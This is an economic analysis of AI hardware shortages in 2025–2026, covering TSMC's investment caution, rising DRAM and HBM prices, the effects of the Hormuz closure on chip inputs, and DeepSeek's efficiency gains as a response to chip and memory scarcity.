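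Buyers gave similar accounts. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in February that the company could grow faster with more supply. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" between chips and energy, and that it was chips again. In March, his colleague Brad Lightcap named memory as a bottleneck.

These executives have a reason to emphasize demand, since investors like to hear that a company could sell more. Their companies' actions are stronger evidence. Anthropic tightened usage limits on its Claude models at busy hours, and Meta planned to keep older data centers running longer because it couldn't buy servers fast enough. But the main constraint differs between companies. Microsoft was more worried about energy than about chips in late 2025, and the data-center delays that caused November's fall in rents suggest that by the end of 2026 chips were no longer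 the main obstacle for every company.

### TSMC's caution

The 2026 shortage began with investment decisions several years earlier. TSMC raised its capital spending sharply in 2021, during the general chip shortage, but cut it in both 2023 and 2024, while the companies buying its customers' chips were greatly increasing their spending on AI. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson calls this the "TSMC brake". He argues that the industry worries about a Chinese attack on TSMC but overlooks the risk that TSMC builds too little, which has already cost the industry money.

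TSMC has good reasons to be careful. Most of a foundry's costs are in its buildings and machines, so they stay almost the same when orders fall. The company had also just seen customers order more chips than they needed during the pandemic and then cancel. Wei admitted he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and spent three or four months talking to customers and to their customers.

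TSMC then raised its capital spending by 37% to $41 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it planned to spend $52–56 billion that year. Wei expected this to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, with a significant increase in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC would mainly try to get more output from its existing fabs.

Thompson accepts that TSMC is acting rationally, but points out that its caution shifts risk to its customers. TSMC bears the loss itself if it builds too much, but if it builds too little, Amazon, Google and others lose revenue, and they have no equally good foundry to turn to. Thompson thinks only a credible competitor, either Samsung or Intel, would make TSMC take more risk. But moving a chip to another company's process takes years and may make the chip worse. Each customer would also benefit if a different customer paid to establish the rival, which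 helps explain why so few have tried.

The criticism of TSMC is fairer for 2026 than for the first AI chip shortage. In 2023 the bottleneck was packaging, and even in early 2025 nearly a third of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity was idle, so extra fabs would not have produced more H100s. But if TSMC had started more fabs in 2023, they would have been opening around the time wafers ran short. The fall in rents in late 2026 also shows why TSMC hesitated. If AI demand weakens before 2028, the new fabs will open during a glut.

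### Do longer lead times slow the growth of compute?

Epoch AI argues that growth in compute will slow even without a disaster, because bigger projects take longer. A company can rent a few hundred accelerators almost immediately, but one that wants tens of millions may have to wait for someone to build a fab.

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting accelerators | About 0 years |
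| $30 million–$1 billion | Buying accelerators | About 0.5 years |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced fab | 4–5 years |

Longer lead times matter because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They prefer to fund a smaller expansion, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. If each expansion takes longer than the last, growth slows. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

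OpenAI's compute was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Suppose instead that growth slows, with each tenfold increase in compute adding a year to the time a 2.2-fold step takes. A 2.2-fold step is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each step takes about a third of a year longer than the one before. The first takes 1 year, the second 1.34, the third 1.68 and so on. Compute would then reach $1 trillion around 2034, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2035.

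The result depends heavily on the assumed delay. If each tenfold increase adds only four months, which Epoch AI considers plausible, the same calculation gives early 2032. Lead times can also shrink under pressure. xAI built its Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while a typical project of that size takes one to two years.

The assumption that investors wait for results before committing more money also looks weaker than it did in 2025. Customers have booked TSMC's 2-nanometer capacity through 2028, and Broadcom and two investment firms plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion covers one gigawatt. Companies that commit this far ahead can start one step before the previous one is finished, which shortens the delay but exposes them to larger losses if demand falls. So far, Epoch AI has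 found no statistically significant further slowdown since 2024 in the growth of computing power sold each quarter.

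## Who gets scarce memory and materials when AI buyers can outbid others?

The average price of DRAM roughly quadrupled in the year to autumn 2026, and sales of phones and personal computers fell by about a fifth. AI companies kept buying because they could pay more for the same memory than phone and PC makers could. When war closed the Strait of Hormuz in early 2026 and cut supplies of gas and helium to Asian fabs, Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid other users for them. Outbidding works only if other industries use enough of the scarce input to give some up, which isn't true of the most specialized parts of an accelerator.

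### How memory ran short

Memory makers produce HBM, the stacked DRAM in accelerators, on the same kind of wafers as ordinary DRAM. A Micron executive cited in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) estimates that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. At that ratio, if a full factory that makes only ordinary DRAM moves a fifth of its wafers to HBM, its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 20% and the new HBM replaces only a third of the lost gigabytes. The factory's total output in gigabytes falls by about 13%.

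Older kinds of memory ran short first. In early 2025, makers began ending production of DDR4, the previous generation of PC memory, and its low-power version for phones, according to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* (2025). The shortage then spread to newer kinds.

AI data centers also needed more ordinary DRAM. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, rely more on general-purpose processors (CPUs), and each CPU needs its own memory. Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) reports Counterpoint's estimate that AI data centers have gone from four GPUs per CPU to two. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks hold 1.5 terabytes of DRAM per CPU, nearly three times as much as the previous generation. Together, these changes would increase the ordinary DRAM for each GPU almost sixfold. Counterpoint Research's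 *Nvidia shift to smartphone-style memory could double server-memory prices by end-2026* (2025) describes how Nvidia had also adopted the low-power memory used in phones. Its servers therefore competed directly with phones for the same memory.

Memory makers had few new fabs on the way. Hutcheson (2025), in *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, sees the shortage as partly a reversal of the chip glut of 2023. Memory revenue fell to about $85–90 billion that year, according to Bajarin (2026), in *Memory's $200B Inflection*. Because fabs take years to build, the ones that makers didn't start then couldn't add supply in 2025 or 2026. Even before 2023, the three large makers had earned too little to build freely. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) expects their DRAM businesses to have about $300 billion left after investment in 2026, 65% more than in the whole previous decade. That implies the three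 together averaged only about $18 billion a year over that decade, less than the $20 billion that a single factory costs, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026).

### The price path

By late 2025 DRAM makers had almost no stock left, according to TelecomLead's *Global DRAM Market Poised for Strong Price Surge in Late 2025* (2025). The DDR5 price below is one that Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, gave to investors. The other prices come from TrendForce, Counterpoint and DRAMeXchange trackers, as reported by I-Connect007, GamesBeat, Rojas, Herbst (2026) in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, Counterpoint Research's *Tight Supply, Rising Prices* (2026) and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

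| Period | Price or change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $8.70 | Contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | up 45–50% on the quarter | Contract prices of ordinary DRAM |
| First quarter 2026 | up 90–95% (forecast) | Contract prices of ordinary DRAM |
| First quarter 2026 | from $450 to over $900 | A 64-gigabyte server module |
| Third quarter 2026 | up 10–20% (forecast) | DRAM prices |
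| September 2026 | $48 | Contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip |
| September 2026 | $26 | An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs |
| October 2026 | $27.50 | An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs |
| Fourth quarter 2026 | up 10–15% (forecast) | Contract prices of ordinary DRAM |

24/7 Wall St.'s *DRAM prices surged 90-95%, memory suppliers booked two years out* (2026) reports a first-quarter rise about as large as forecast. The DDR5 chip's price rose 5.5-fold in 11 months, an average of 17% a month. The DDR4 chip's price rose for 19 months in a row through October 2026. That rise began in April 2025, soon after makers started closing the older lines.

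Contract prices rose much faster than in the chip shortage that began in 2020. This was a fast price response by the standards of the table in the first section. The faster rise also left a smaller gap between contract and spot prices than in the earlier shortage. Team Group's chief executive, Gerry Chen, put the spot premium at 30–50% in November 2026, far below what brokers charged in that shortage.

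Fear of shortage added to demand in 2026, as it had in earlier shortages. Counterpoint had expected prices to rise only 5–10% in the third quarter, but raised its forecast when customers brought their orders forward.

### How much of the revenue growth was price?

DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was close to $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, by Counterpoint's count. Dividing the growth in revenue by the growth in gigabits shipped gives the change in the average price:

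new price / old price = (new revenue / old revenue) / (new shipments / old shipments)

Counterpoint also reported that shipments grew by about 4%, but 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) specifies that this is growth over the previous quarter, while the 369% growth in revenue covers a year. Dividing 4.69 by 1.04 gives a price 4.5 times as high, which is right only if shipments also grew by about 4% over the year.

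DRAM shipments probably grew by more than the 4.5-fold price estimate assumes. Counterpoint expected world DRAM output to grow by about 24% in 2026, according to SemiMedia. If third-quarter shipments grew that much from a year earlier, the average price was 3.8 times as high. A range of 3.8 to 4.5 is safer than either number.

The price change is clearer for flash memory because the revenue and shipment figures both cover a year. Choi (2026) reports in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* that revenue rose about 400% while shipments rose 14%, so the average price was about 4.4 times what it had been a year earlier. Part of that increase came from a shift toward expensive drives for data centers.

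Shipments grew in both markets, so the shortage was a demand shock. Memory manufacturers were producing more than ever, but phone and PC makers still got less.

### Accelerator makers bought early

AI buyers secured HBM for 2026 more through early contracts than through high bids. Micron's chief executive told investors that the company had already agreed the price and volume of all its HBM for 2026. Buyers of ordinary DRAM then bid up its price, while HBM prices in the second quarter of 2026 were lower than a year earlier, according to GamesBeat (2026). HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter, but revenue from DDR, the standard memory in PCs and servers, rose by 500%.

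TechInsights found that by the second quarter, HBM sold for nearly the same price as ordinary DRAM. HBM takes three times the wafer capacity per gigabit, so if TechInsights meant the price per gigabit, an HBM wafer earned only about a third as much as an ordinary one. In that case, makers had good reason to move wafers back to ordinary memory unless HBM buyers paid more. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that in October, Counterpoint research director MS Hwang put DRAM at about $2 a gigabit, up from 20–30 cents, and said the newest HBM was heading toward $4.

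Accelerator makers can afford higher memory prices. An accelerator with 192 gigabytes of HBM holds 1,536 gigabits, so a rise in the price of HBM from $2 to $4 a gigabit adds about $3,100 to its cost. An accelerator that sells for $40,000 at Nvidia's gross margin of 75% brings in $30,000 above its production cost. The 4 gigabytes of DRAM in a cheap phone cost about $8 at 25 cents a gigabit and $61 at $1.90. The maker of a $150 phone can't absorb the extra $53, and many buyers won't pay it.

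### Who gave way

TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments had fallen by about 20% by the third quarter of 2026. IDC forecast that phone shipments would fall by 16.7% over the whole year. Samsung made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion) in the third quarter, while its mobile and network division made a loss.

Manufacturers also put less memory in each device. In December 2025 PC makers were replacing standard 512-gigabyte drives with 256-gigabyte ones, according to NAND Research's *Memory & NAND Market Update* (2025), and Dell was raising prices by 15–20%. GamesBeat reports that some manufacturers concentrated on premium models instead. Apple raised iPhone 18 Pro starting prices by $100 and then reportedly cut component orders. In July, Hwang (2026) reported higher prices for consoles and cheap phones, and lower sales targets at small phone makers.

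These losses give a rough idea of how strongly phone and PC makers respond to memory prices. If they bought 20% less memory when its price rose to between 3.8 and 4.5 times its old level, their elasticity of demand was 0.15–0.17. They must have cut purchases by more than 20%, since each device also held less memory. If the average device had 15% less, the elasticity was 0.26–0.29. These estimates assume that phones and PCs would otherwise have sold as well as the year before, and that their makers paid average prices.

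Data centers economized too, but mainly to open sooner. Hwang describes technology companies buying more of the lower-capacity modules and planning to upgrade them later. High prices were also pushing customers to reuse DRAM from old data centers, according to Counterpoint Research. But Yole Group's *Market Monitor* argues that AI companies and cloud providers respond less to price than makers of consumer electronics and cars, because they don't want to fall behind in AI.

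Other customers had to match what cloud companies paid or lose their share. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM was in personal computers, though he later complained that people had taken the remark out of context.

### Contracts for 2027 and 2028

TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) describes large buyers committing to supply years ahead. By October 2026, long-term agreements covered more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. These agreements assure buyers of supply and give makers some assurance that a new fab will have customers, but they leave less for everyone else to bid on and may lead to double ordering. North American cloud companies ordered still more server memory after signing multi-year agreements. Evertiq reports that these extra orders were the main cause of the third quarter's price rise.

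Contracts do not protect all buyers equally. In late 2025 some suppliers were moving from fixed to floating prices mid-quarter. Chen complained that Team Group couldn't get enough memory under its contracts and had to pay the spot premium for the rest.

Supply may get worse for buyers without large agreements. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters, but TrendForce expects total shipments to grow. Both forecasts could be right if the sources mean only the supply left for these buyers.

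### When will the memory shortage end?

Most forecasts of the longest shortages come from companies that sell memory. These companies profit if customers expect a long shortage, because worried customers sign long agreements at high prices. The forecasts below come from *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist* (Herbst, TechRadar, Rojas, Udinmwen, 2026) and *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (凤凰网, 2026).

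| Forecaster | Interest | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Adata's chairman | Sells memory modules | Shortage could last another decade |
| SK Hynix | Makes memory | Shortage until 2030 |
| Team Group's chief executive | Sells memory modules | Balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest |
| Transcend's chairman | Sells memory modules | Prices level off, with little chance of a fall |
| Counterpoint | Sells market research | High prices through 2027; main new fabs produce from 2028 |
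| Deloitte | Consultancy | Little new fab capacity until 2029 or 2030 |
| Willy Shih, Harvard Business School | No obvious interest | New fabs reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 |

Shih also warns that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, points to a similar risk of overcapacity. Several makers are investing at the same time based on today's prices, and their main new fabs may open within about a year of each other. If some current orders are duplicates, demand will be lower than makers expect when those fabs open.

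Inelastic demand would make prices fall steeply. If demand across the whole market had an elasticity between 0.15 and 0.27, a supply 10% larger than buyers wanted at the old price would lower that price by 30–47%. TechInsights expects long-term agreements to make the cycle milder and keep profit margins above those of earlier cycles. Both effects depend on whether customers honor the agreements once they can buy memory for less elsewhere.

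### Gas and helium after the closure of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. The stoppage cut off about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30–40% of their electricity from gas. The Persian Gulf also supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers and as an inert gas.

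Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) argued that even many more months of closure would probably not interrupt AI chip production, mainly because energy is a small part of a chipmaker's costs. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial price, this cost about $3 billion, less than 3% of the company's revenue. TSMC and SK Hynix both had operating margins above 50%, and Nvidia's gross margin was 70–75%.

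Epoch AI concluded that electricity prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs. If electricity costs 3% of revenue and operating profit is 50% of revenue, its price can rise almost 18-fold before the profit is gone. One estimate put European gas prices after a year-long closure at almost four times their pre-war level. Even if TSMC's electricity became four times as expensive, its operating margin would fall only from 50% to 41%.

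Price matters less if the government decides who gets electricity. Taiwan and South Korea might cut off businesses to keep homes supplied, but Epoch AI expected fabs to be the last industrial customers to lose power. Taiwan's government also had assurances of gas from a major producer.

Existing data centers could also absorb higher costs. A year's electricity for an H100 cost about $1,000 at American prices, while renting it out brought in over $15,000. Planned data centers in Europe and Asia were more vulnerable, because a 10–20% increase in total costs could stop some of them.

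Epoch AI acknowledged that the helium argument was less certain. The argument relied on experts who told the New York Times that chipmakers could outbid other users, although the logistics might be difficult. South Korea claimed to have enough helium through June, and its memory makers were trying to get more from the United States.

Memory output in the following months was consistent with the forecast. Shipments of DRAM and flash grew between the second and third quarters, after the date South Korea had given for its helium reserves. The war also can't have caused most of the rise in memory prices, because the steepest increases began before the strait closed.

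But this only partly tested the argument. On April 8, the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire that was supposed to reopen the strait, though shipping had not meaningfully resumed a day later. Growing output shows that the memory fabs had enough gas and helium, but not whether they outbid other users, used reserves or found new suppliers.

### When there is nobody left to outbid

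Outbidding moves a shortage to other users. Suppose the highest bidders normally use a share *a* of some input, and a shock removes a share *s* of its supply. If they keep buying as much as before, the whole shortfall lands on other users, as it does on spot buyers of memory:

other users' loss = s / (1 − a)

This can't exceed 100%. Once other users have nothing left to give up, the highest bidders also lose at least

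unavoidable loss = 1 − (1 − s) / a

The table applies these formulas to a one-third loss, using Epoch AI's shares for helium and, from the first section, for AI chip production in 2025.

| Input | Highest bidders and their normal share | Other users' loss | Highest bidders' unavoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | Chipmakers, 24% | 44% | None |
| Advanced processor wafers | AI chip designers, 12% | 38% | None |
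| CoWoS packaging | AI chip designers, 90% | 100% | 26% |

Other helium users include hospitals with MRI scanners, research laboratories and makers of optical fiber. They would have to cut their use by nearly half for chipmakers to avoid any cut.

Paying more can't protect AI companies as a group from a packaging shortage. It would help somewhat with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because makers could replace some lost output by diverting wafers from ordinary DRAM, if the stacking equipment survived. Each gigabyte of HBM recovered this way would leave other users with about three gigabytes less memory.

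If the accelerators themselves are missing, *a* is close to 1 and nearly the whole loss falls on AI. AI companies can still outbid each other, but that only changes which of them gets the chips.

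## Do shortages lead users to need less hardware?

Shortages push engineers to use less of whatever is scarce, often within a year or two. The best test for AI is China, where the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips since October 2022. The Chinese company DeepSeek has since published methods that cut the computation and memory its models need, in some cases by 90%. But much of this progress would probably have happened without the restrictions, and developers used the savings to run larger models on longer tasks. Some algorithmic progress also seems to depend on having more compute.

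### Why scarcity should encourage innovation

The theory of induced innovation goes back to the economist John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventions that save it become more profitable. Daron Acemoglu later showed that scarcity can also have the opposite effect, because inventors earn less from improving an input that few people can get. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, uses a version of Acemoglu's model in which a new machine design for a particular input is worth

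value = β × p^(1/α) × Z / r

Here *Z* is the quantity of the input, *p* is the price of the finished product, *α* is the input's share of production costs, *r* is the interest rate and *β* is a constant. Suppose the input makes up half of costs and its supply falls by half. If the product's price rises by 50%, the design is worth 1.5² × 0.5 = 1.125 times as much as before. If the price rises by only 30%, the design is worth about 0.85 times as much, and inventors gain more by improving a substitute.

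Innovation mostly saves the scarce input if the elasticity of substitution between the inputs is below 1, and mostly makes the more abundant substitute more useful if it is above 1. Chinese AI developers have done both, by getting more out of each Nvidia chip and by adapting their models to Huawei's chips.

### Cotton and rare earths

In 1860 Britain got 77% of its raw cotton from the United States. The American Civil War sharply reduced these imports from 1861, and British textile output fell by as much as half. India was the only other large supplier, but Indian cotton contained more dirt, and its small seeds were hard to remove with machines made for American cotton.

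Hanlon sorted British patents from 1855 to 1876 into 22 kinds of machine for preparing and spinning fiber. Three of these dealt with seeds and dirt. Their share of the patents was 4–6% before the war, rose above 15% during it and fell back to 6% by 1867. Patents for these three roughly tripled relative to the other 19.

The first improvements came within a year, because manufacturers could modify existing machines. One firm, Dobson & Barlow, received orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines, which clean the fibers. New gins, which remove seeds, took longer, and patents for them peaked in 1863–64.

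The saving in cotton was small. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of their Indian cotton in 1862 and 15.5–17.9% in 1866–68, so each pound eventually yielded 5–8% more yarn. Inventors also had reason to expect a long shortage, because many people doubted that the American South could grow as much cotton without slavery. They would have had less reason to respond to a disruption they expected to end within months.

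Rare earths are a closer match for accelerators because they have few substitutes and one dominant supplier. After China tightened its export limits in 2010, prices rose by a factor of 10 to 45 and stayed high for about five years. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find patents that improve or replace the use of rare earths and assign them to industries. Outside China, these patents increased more in industries that depended heavily on rare earths, especially on elements that were hard to replace. They showed no clear increase in China, where rare earths were still abundant. About a year after prices peaked, a South Korean firm applied for a patent on a position sensor without rare-earth magnets, citing the price increase as a reason.

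Patents are an imperfect measure of savings. The language model counted golf balls made with neodymium-catalyzed rubber as an improvement in the use of rare earths, though they may not save any. Still, the surge in rare-earth patents disappeared after China lifted the restrictions in 2015. In both cases, scarcity led to a burst of innovation that faded once supply recovered.

### How DeepSeek trained a model with fewer chips

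DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. This widely quoted cost leaves out earlier experiments. Buying 2,048 chips at $25,000 each, a typical price for an H100, would have cost about $51 million.

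V3 saves computation with a mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into many specialized parts and uses only a few of them for each token (a short piece of text, often part of a word). DeepSeek's later V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 49 billion, or 3%, for each token. Google had published large models of this kind before 2022, so the idea did not come from the chip restrictions.

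DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers (FP8) instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Each number takes half the memory, and the H800 can process about twice as many per second. Because rounding errors can spoil training, DeepSeek scaled small blocks of numbers separately, added up results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. The survey *DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the relative error stayed below 0.25% in tests on two models.

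Other developers would probably have adopted FP8 even without a shortage. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) acknowledges that Nvidia's software had supported FP8 training for some time, although no large open model had used it before V3.

The restrictions more clearly influenced how V3 moves data. Because the H800's connections were slow, DeepSeek chose which experts would handle each token partly to limit traffic between machines. A developer with ordinary H100s would have gained less from this.

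The restrictions' overall contribution is hard to estimate because there is no good comparison group. American developers publish much less about their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether those developers need more chips for the same result. V3 also appeared 26 months after the first restrictions, too late to count as a fast response by the standard in the first section. By then every AI developer had reason to cut costs.

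### Running models on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek has adapted its models to Huawei's Ascend chips, much as British engineers adapted their machines to Indian cotton and carmakers rewrote firmware for other microcontrollers. This requires new versions of the low-level programs that carry out each calculation on the chip. DeepSeek released several of these for Ascend in September 2026. In December it published the code it uses to run its V4.1-Flash model for customers on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

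凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports DeepSeek's performance figures for running a finished model on Huawei's chips. With inputs averaging 98,440 tokens, the system typically began to answer after 0.28 seconds and then produced about 138 tokens a second for a single user. DeepSeek estimated that each chip brought in about 118 yuan ($17) an hour at off-peak prices, so the chips appear good enough for a paid service. The figures don't show how well the chips would train a new model.

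DeepSeek could process about 26,000 new input tokens a second on a single chip, or 930,000 counting tokens whose results it could reuse. It had already processed 97.2% of the input, such as the earlier part of a conversation, so it had to compute only the rest. Reusing stored results greatly reduced the processing power needed, which is useful when processors are scarcer than memory.

Replacing Nvidia's chips has still been slow. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei in 2028, or perhaps as early as 2027, which would be four to six years after the first restrictions.

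### Chips still limited Chinese developers

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said the Pro version would cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller Flash version because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Geo.tv (2026). The company expected Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei launched large numbers of Ascend 950 systems later that year.

In May, before those systems were due, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent. Some other providers were raising prices by as much as 463%, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. Either capacity was less tight than DeepSeek had suggested, or the company accepted lower margins to win customers.

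Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had clearer capacity problems. In July it stopped accepting new subscribers for its Kimi K3 model because it was short of compute, according to Shen's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026). Its next model, K3.1 Pro, cost about a third less per token, but some subscribers complained that their usage limits had tightened. *KIMI之殇* (虎嗅网, 2026) describes one developer's test of 49 requests, which suggested that an old subscription provided almost twice as much use as a new one at the same price.

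*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that the model's reasoning is about three to six months behind that of the best models. The small gap suggests Chinese developers make good use of limited hardware, though followers can also learn from the leaders' work. By September, V4.1-Flash matched leading American models on many tests but not on the hardest tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) argues that further advances will depend on scaling up data, models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), all of which take compute.

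### Saving memory after prices rose

As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This key-value cache normally sits in HBM and grows with the length of the text. AI agents need especially large caches because they may read hundreds of thousands of tokens during one task.

DeepSeek made large cuts to the cache in 2026, when memory prices were rising steeply. The V4 figures below are for texts of one million tokens, and the savings in computation are smaller for shorter texts.

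| Model | Compared with | Size of cache | Computation per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | V3.2 | 10% | 27% |
| V4-Flash, April 2026 | V3.2 | 7% | 10% |
| V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | V4-Flash | about 25% | – |

V4 combines the cache entries of neighboring tokens and, in part of the model, looks up only the most relevant ones. V4.1-Flash also shares entries between layers of the model and stores them as 4-bit numbers. Its cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 gigabytes for a million tokens. With as many bytes per token as DeepSeek's first model used, a million tokens would take about 390 gigabytes, more than two accelerators with 192 gigabytes each could hold.

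DeepSeek also keeps caches in cheaper storage to reuse them later. V4.1-Flash needs about an eighth as much of this storage as V4-Flash, partly because it discards some results and recalculates them approximately when needed.

DeepSeek's cache shrank faster around the time memory prices rose. By the company's figures, it shrank about eightfold between the first model in late 2023 and V3.2 in late 2025, and then almost 60-fold by September 2026. That is consistent with induced innovation, but prices probably can't explain all of it. The steepest price rises began in the last quarter of 2025, and DeepSeek had to design and train V4 before its April release. Its papers give the growing use of agents as the reason for the work, so it would probably have made some of these savings even if memory had stayed cheap.

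A smaller cache saves less hardware than the table may suggest, because the model also takes up memory. If the cache fills 60% of the memory in use and the model fills the rest, cutting the cache to a quarter of its size lowers total memory use by 45%. DeepSeek also warns that the new shortcuts may cause errors in situations it hasn't tested.

Users can save compute even faster by accepting slightly worse answers. V4.1-Flash has a setting, up to 100, for how much it reasons. Values of 60–80 give most of the accuracy of the maximum setting with less than half the tokens. If chip supply halted, AI companies could make a change like this within days.

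### Does finding better algorithms need more compute?

A chip shortage could slow the progress in algorithms that would make up for it. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain by changing one part of a small model at a time and measuring how much compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for other innovations brought the total to a factor of 76.

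They then trained models of several sizes with two designs, the transformer used in modern language models and the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. If the avoidable part of a model's error falls in proportion to compute^(−a) with the old design and compute^(−b) with the new one, then

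saving factor ∝ (compute used by the old design)^(1 − a/b)

For example, if *a* is 0.08 and *b* is 0.10, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the saving factor four times as large.

Extrapolation to 2023 training budgets suggests that the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data by a factor of 3.7, and the remaining innovations by a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total reduction of about 3,360-fold. The first two, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

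Algorithms therefore helped developers with growing budgets much more than others. Over those 11 years, a developer with a small, fixed budget would have seen an 8- to 76-fold gain, or 21–48% a year. Developers at the frontier, whose budgets grew, gained about 110% a year.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on chip supply may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Researchers could also miss good ideas, because a method that works best at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment. Even a method for saving compute can take a lot of compute to develop. DeepSeek tested FP8 on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it in V3.

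The study's main weakness is its long extrapolation. Its largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is about a million times the smallest one used to fit the trend. A small error in the exponents would considerably change the factor of 352. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the LSTMs, and that they did not test training data or innovations after 2023. The study covers only training efficiency, so it leaves out savings such as DeepSeek's smaller cache, which make finished models cheaper to run.

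*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another explanation. Researchers may have developed methods that favor large scale because compute was growing. If compute had stayed flat, they might have looked for methods that work better at a fixed scale. This is an argument from induced innovation, and no past episode has tested it.

Existing hardware would keep running during a halt in chip supply, so researchers would still have access to far more compute than a few years earlier, though their experiments would have to compete with paying customers for it. Progress would probably slow rather than stop. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that smaller developers can keep catching up in the long run as long as the field shares some of its progress, but that they will do so more slowly if leading companies keep their best methods secret.

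### Savings that increase demand

Developers have used much of what they saved to build larger models and handle longer texts. DeepSeek used V4's savings to handle texts of up to a million tokens as standard, and V4.1-Flash has nearly twice as many parameters as V4-Flash. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that lower costs also helped other Chinese developers move to trillion-parameter models. By June 2026, AI models in China were processing about 500 trillion tokens a day, nearly four times as many as in December 2025, according to 虎嗅网.

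Savings can even increase the total demand for chips. If the price of an AI task falls in proportion to the hardware it needs, then

hardware wanted / hardware wanted before = k^(1 − e)

where *k* is the hardware needed per task compared with before and *e* is the elasticity of demand for tasks. If the hardware per task halves and the elasticity is 0.5, customers want 29% less hardware. With an elasticity of 1.5, they want 41% more. The growth in China doesn't show which case applies, because better models and new uses also attracted customers.

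When no new chips are available, halving the hardware needed per task doubles the number of tasks that existing chips can do, whatever the elasticity. But if the elasticity is above 1, the saving also pushes chip prices up further, because each chip becomes more valuable.

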